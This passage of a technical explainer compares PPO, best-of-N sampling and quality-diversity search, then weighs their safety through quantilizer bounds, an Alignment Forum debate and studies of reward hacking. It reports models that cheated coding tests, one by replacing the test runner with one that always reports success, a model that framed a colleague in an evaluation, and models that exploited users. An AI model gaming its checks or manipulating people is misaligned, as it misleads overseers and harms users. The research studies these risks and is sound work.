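One way to limit the loss is to make variety part of the reward. DARLING (Meta, 2025) combines the quality score with a learned measure of how much a response differs in meaning from others to the same prompt. SetPO (2026) adds a bonus to each response's advantage based on how much it increases the variety of its group. Other methods, like *InfAlign*, train a model for use with best-of-N sampling. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares several that draw a group of responses and reward only the best one, so a risky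 response that fails doesn't lower the reward. *WebGPT* had suggested this kind of training.

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, bring in a quality-diversity archive. Their task is to turn questions about a database into queries in SQL, a programming language for databases. There are often several correct queries, for instance one that joins two tables and one that nests a search inside another. Before training, MAP-Elites uses the unchanged model to build an archive for each of 1,000 questions:

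1. A second language model studies some correct queries and lists general approaches, including ones that have not yet appeared.
2. The search picks an approach that is missing from the archive, together with a stored query that uses a different one.
3. The model rewrites the stored query to follow the new approach.
4. If the result is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it really uses, provided that the cell is empty or holds a longer query.

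GRPO then trains the model while a second loss keeps the archived queries likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}.$$

The replay loss is the average per-token negative log-probability of queries from the archive, and $\mu$ is 0.05. The finished model does not use the archive when it answers.

On BIRD, the question set that supplied the training data, every training method raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. With 128 attempts, the original model solved 73.6% of questions. Training with GRPO, SetPO or a third method lowered this to 68–69%, while EliteReplay raised it to 74.8% and MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard questions, left it nearly unchanged at 73.7%.

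MaxRL and EliteReplay look almost the same by that measure, but EliteReplay's correct answers are more varied. Moussa and colleagues counted distinct correct strategies from the structure of each query, using a different definition from the one that guided the search. In 128 attempts per question, EliteReplay produced an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies and MaxRL produced 6.2. EliteReplay kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies, while the other methods kept 34–39%. On databases not seen in training, it kept 60% and the others kept 30–37%.

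This variety helped with questions that have two valid readings. For example, "employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who ever worked there. With 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both readings of such questions 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other trained models. The original model covered both 37.0% of the time, so replay reduced the loss from training but did not prevent it.

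One of the competing methods, DPH-F, is also designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, but only on questions that model already solves reliably. These comparisons therefore do not fully separate the effect of a varied archive from the effect of replaying correct answers in general. The experiments also used one small model, and a program can sort database queries into strategies by their structure. For poems, both the quality score and the strategies would depend on a judge.

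### The three methods side by side

The table covers each method in its basic form, with a learned reward.

| | PPO | Best-of-N | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the language model | Weights | Text output | Text output and control of the prompt |
| Other models needed | Reward, value and reference models | Reward model | Judge for quality, and often for descriptors |
| Cost | One large training run, then one generation per answer | $N$ generations and $N$ scores per answer | Hundreds or thousands of generations and scores per archive |
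| Reach | Can make rare responses common on many prompts, if the reward gives credit for steps towards them | Makes a response at most $N$ times as likely, on one prompt | Can build rare responses step by step, but only for the archive's own task |
| Diversity | Often falls for everyone who uses the model | Falls as $N$ grows, but the model keeps its original range | High along the descriptors, with no protection for other differences |
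| Failure under a wrong reward | The model learns the error and may repeat it on many prompts | The selected response is more likely to be an overrated one as $N$ grows | Overrated texts keep their cells and pass their faults on |

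## Is selecting outputs safer than training on the reward?

Best-of-N sampling makes any outcome at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, however the reward model scores it. PPO has no such guarantee. Best-of-N also leaves the weights unchanged, so a response that exploits the reward model doesn't affect answers to later prompts. But the guarantee weakens when a system chooses many actions in a row, and it no longer holds once a developer trains a model on the selected responses.

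### A limit on rare outcomes

Take any kind of response we want to avoid, such as dangerous medical advice, and suppose the reference model gives one with probability $p$. Best-of-N can return dangerous advice only if at least one of the $N$ samples contains it, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns dangerous advice}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

If one in a million of the model's samples contains dangerous advice, best-of-64 returns dangerous advice at most 64 times in a million. This limit doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds even if the reward model ranks dangerous advice above everything else. If the reward model gives dangerous advice a median score, best-of-64 almost never returns it.

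The limit offers little protection unless the reference model rarely produces dangerous replies. If one reply in a hundred is dangerous and the reward model scores such replies highest, best-of-64 returns one 47% of the time. Even rarer replies matter in a large service. With single samples, a service that answers a million questions a day would give a one-in-a-million reply about once a day. With best-of-64, it might give 64 a day.

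The same factor limits average harm. If each response has a cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[c] = \sum_y \pi_N(y \mid x)\, c(y) \le N \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, c(y) = N\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with this kind of guarantee in 2015. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by a proxy for what we want and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Each remaining action is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most $1/q$ times as large. MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), gives the limits as 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for $q = 0.1$ and 100 times for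 $q = 0.01$.

Choosing at random from the top $N/M$ samples, one of the remedies for overoptimization described earlier, approaches a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$ as $N$ grows. Taylor proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of all rules that make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Best-of-N differs slightly from a quantilizer and scores a little lower under the same limit. With a limit of 64, the quantilizer's average choice is at the 99.2nd percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 98.5th for best-of-64.

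The guarantee depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy reward $U$ plus a hidden reward $I$. If the hidden reward never exceeds $c$ and averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q},$$

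where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is its average proxy reward. When $c = 0$, hidden effects can only be harmful, and the formula reduces to the simple rule of $1/q$ times the cost. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ could pick only from the harmful half, and its hidden reward would average $-10$, exactly what the formula allows.

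If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution comes with a guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, argues that both may be unlimited for a fully autonomous system, because its actions can have complex later effects. A single answer that a person reads before acting on it is closer to the case the theory covers.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one, a walking robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and PPO taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$ on the walking task, did substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so most of their safety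 came from staying close to what people had done.

### Why PPO and archives have no such limit

PPO's small steps compound. If each batch makes a response 20% more likely, the response is more than 64 times as likely after 23 batches, and the algorithm doesn't stop the increase there.

A KL penalty does not limit how much more likely an individual response can become either, because it penalizes only the average logarithm of the change in probability. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.17 nats from the reference model and produces a one-in-a-million response at most 64 times in a million. Another policy 3.17 nats away could produce that response 27% of the time. When rewards are bounded, the increase is limited under the tilted distribution, but the limit can be very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, a response can become up to about 500 million times as likely.

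The limit doesn't apply to quality-diversity search either, because its prompts change as the archive evolves. If each of ten rounds doubles the probability of some feature, the feature ends up about a thousand times as likely.

### Does training separate the score from the quality?

The case for selection goes beyond rare outcomes. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, started a long exchange about the other arguments with his 2022 Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. He wrote that RLHF did not seem worse to him than other ways of getting useful output from a model, including generating 100 outputs and having another model select the best.

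A commenter who writes as davidad disagreed. People prefer impressive-looking but invented answers to "I don't know", so their feedback is systematically wrong. In ordinary text, passages that look well reasoned tend to be coherent and consistent with known facts, and a pretrained language model preserves some of that correlation. davidad argued that reinforcement learning applies pressure to break the correlation, whereas filtering finished responses preserves it.

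Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave an example with two correlated Gaussian variables. Suppose $X$ is a response's score and $Y$ is its true quality, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The winner under best-of-1,000 has an average score of 3.24. Responses with high scores tend to be better, so its average quality also rises, to 1.62 (0.5 × 3.24). Training could reach the same average score by shifting the distribution of $X$ upwards without changing $Y$, which would leave the average quality at 0.

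Shlegeris's reply was that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the tilted distribution, which generally has no more of this problem than best-of-N. Jenner's example supports him if we calculate the KL divergence. Raising the average score by $a$ and the average quality by $b$, with correlation $\rho$, costs

$$\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} \text{ nats}.$$

Raising the score by 3.24 without changing quality produces a KL divergence of 7.0 nats from the reference model. If quality also rises by 1.62, the divergence is only 5.2 nats, because the new responses still have the combination of score and quality that the reference model usually produces. The KL penalty is therefore smaller when quality also improves, and the tilted distribution raises both by these amounts.

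### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues give a general form of this reply. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about what a good response looks like and the reward as evidence. The tilted distribution is the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. In the rain poem example, a reward of 1 for rhyme multiplies the even prior odds by $e$ when $\beta = 1$, which gives the same 73% as before.

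Training with a KL penalty and filtering are then two ways to approximate the same posterior. For example, with a pass-or-fail score, the posterior can be the reference distribution restricted to responses that pass. Sampling from the reference distribution until a response passes draws from exactly that posterior.

Korbak and colleagues say this view separates two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating it badly. If the reward is flawed, training and filtering have the same wrong target. davidad's argument is therefore strongest where a network approximates its target badly.

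Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a network that divides its effort among three parts. Part A makes text both true and persuasive, part B makes it only true, and part C makes it only persuasive. We can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose the parts start with equal shares, their outputs average 1, 1 and 2 respectively, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The original model then averages 1.0 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth.

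Training for persuasiveness puts all the effort into part C, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. Best-of-1,000 sampling from the original model reaches about 2.5 for persuasiveness and 1.4 for truth. But filtering can be impractical. If part C averaged 5, training would reach a persuasiveness of 5, and filtering would need about ten billion samples to find a response that persuasive.

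Paul Christiano replied that this model cannot represent the distribution that the KL penalty favours, and that when there is a penalty, only such a limit could cause the mismatch. He thought that without a penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seemed quite similar in practice. Marks also doubted that his example explained much of the overoptimization seen in experiments, because best-of-N also overoptimizes. Shlegeris pointed to Gao and colleagues' finding that the relation between proxy and gold reward was similar for both methods.

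### When the score has one very large error

LawrenceC, another commenter, pointed out that the defence of the KL penalty fails if the proxy contains very large errors. For example, a reference model might be equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Picking at random from the sentences that score above 99 would return the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries.

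The tilted distribution produces the adversarial sentence more than half the time unless $\beta$ is above about 7,200. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the reward has almost no useful effect. Capping the scores at 100 would solve the problem here, but only because we know the highest legitimate score.

Jenner wondered whether filtering seems safer only because people never filter strongly enough to match a fine-tuned model. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning often finds sentences that the reference model would write at most once in about $10^{13}$ ($e^{30}$) attempts, and that nobody will ever draw that many samples. He did not think best-of-$10^{13}$ would be clearly safe. The $N$-fold limit gives no protection at that $N$, since a response with a probability of one in ten trillion could become common.

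Jenner also thought that very strong filtering could destroy the link between score and quality. His remaining, narrower claim against training was that, for the same amount of optimisation, it may reach a high score in a different and worse way. Rohin Shah, by contrast, expected filtering to have more trouble with extreme outputs than training, because filtering can raise the score only by finding increasingly extreme samples.

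### Is the extra safety worth the cost?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn objects that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. A single sample from a model of human behaviour is about as safe and as capable as a person. Taking the best of many samples might produce the ideas of a brilliant biologist on an unusually good day, or the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be one, since both are rare in the base distribution.

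The compute required also rises quickly. Choosing the best of 64 samples applies six bits of optimisation (2^6 = 64), and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Jermyn therefore thinks quantilizers would struggle to compete with larger models trained for longer.

One commenter accepts most of this but questions the comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a trusted base distribution, not safer than the base distribution itself. They make sense when that distribution is safe and a task needs only mild filtering. The commenter thinks the bigger danger is that the base distribution might not be safe. The commenter also suggests avoiding the extra compute at run time by training a second model on the filtered outputs, which is distillation.

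### Many steps

An agent that browses the web or edits files makes many choices, and each one changes the situation for the next. If it uses best-of-N at each of $T$ steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $N^T$ times as likely. With $N = 4$ and ten steps, that is up to about a million times.

Suppose a serious accident requires three mistakes in a row, and the reference model makes each one 1% of the time, so the probability of the accident is one in a million. If the reward model scores each mistake above the alternatives, best-of-64 at every step raises the probability of each mistake to 47% and of the accident to 11%. If the agent instead completed 64 whole runs in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and the reward model selected one of them, the probability of an accident would stay below 64 in a million. This isn't possible when the actions have real effects, because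 the 63 rejected runs would have effects too, and some of those, such as sent emails, can't be undone.

Block-by-block selection of text has the same weakness. Choosing among six versions of each of 13 blocks can make a response up to 13 billion times as likely as under ordinary sampling, though it takes about as much compute as best-of-6.

MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers do poorly. A later Alignment Forum post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the idea to repeated decisions by adding a penalty to the reward. It assumes that the hidden harms of different steps are independent, and it gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of situations. Independence seems hardest to assume when harm builds up over several steps, as with the three mistakes above.

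### Does learning to exploit a reward spread?

Training carries improvements from one prompt to another, and it might also carry bad behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that this happened in reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that discovered how to cheat the tests later showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations. In a smaller comparison in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model that learned to cheat under a weak grader also showed some other misaligned behaviours.

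Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models and found a weaker effect. When prompts described the possible cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. The four runs they highlight as most misaligned in that set-up behaved badly in only 4% to 6% of tests on average. The rates reached 13% when the models instead learned about the cheats from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, and one model did so 65% of the time.

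A later replication found a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a program could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, kept misalignment close to that of models that had never cheated. Presenting cheating as acceptable in documents given to the model before reinforcement learning did not work. Those models described cheating favourably but ended up more misaligned.

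Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no wider misalignment in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of these tasks without telling them about possible cheats. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet scores stayed near zero on six misalignment evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, apart from one evaluation that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

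The models, tasks and hints all differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that varied tasks taught separate tricks instead of a general character, and that in the earlier studies, documents about reward hacking might have linked such tricks to a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Published results may also exaggerate the problem, since a comment on their post mentions several unpublished, failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning.

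### Fixed weights and trained winners

Best-of-N with fixed weights cannot cause this kind of spread. It can still return a program that cheats its tests, and does so more often as $N$ grows, but the next prompt goes to the same model. That reference model keeps any tendency to cheat that it learned in earlier training. In an archive, a cheating program's trick can spread to later programs through the prompt, but this stops when the search ends.

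Distillation removes this protection because it trains a model on the selected responses. If the reference model cheats once in a thousand attempts and the reward model always ranks cheating first, best-of-64 sampling selects a cheating response for 6.2% of prompts. A training set built from 10,000 prompts would then contain about 620 cheating responses, compared with about 10 in a set of single samples.

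In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, could exploit users who wanted approval for harmful plans, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. GRPO compared only five responses per prompt, so a model rarely learned from behaviour that its safety training had made unlikely. On one of the tasks, two models without safety training exploited users far more than safety-trained models of the same size. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that models can learn rare harmful strategies from methods that train on the top responses from a large pool. This warning would apply to distilled best-of-N with a large $N$, since it also trains on top responses.

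A small share of bad training examples can cause misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code. A developer who distilled best-of-N on programming tasks might therefore see good results on general safety tests and miss bad behaviour that appears only in contexts resembling those tasks.

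Yudelson and Ivanov's results also suggest that distillation is risky. Fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour made both of their models broadly misaligned, even though reinforcement learning had not. But those examples came from outside the models, whereas distillation usually trains a model on its own samples. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own outputs tended to leave less misalignment, though still some. None of these studies trained a model on best-of-N winners, so the size of the risk is unknown.

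Cheating outputs are easier to filter out with distillation than with PPO, because a developer can collect all the winning outputs before training and have a second scorer or a person remove the ones that cheat. Inoculation prompting is a less certain remedy. It worked for Jose and Stastny, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, and Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could later trigger the bad behaviour.
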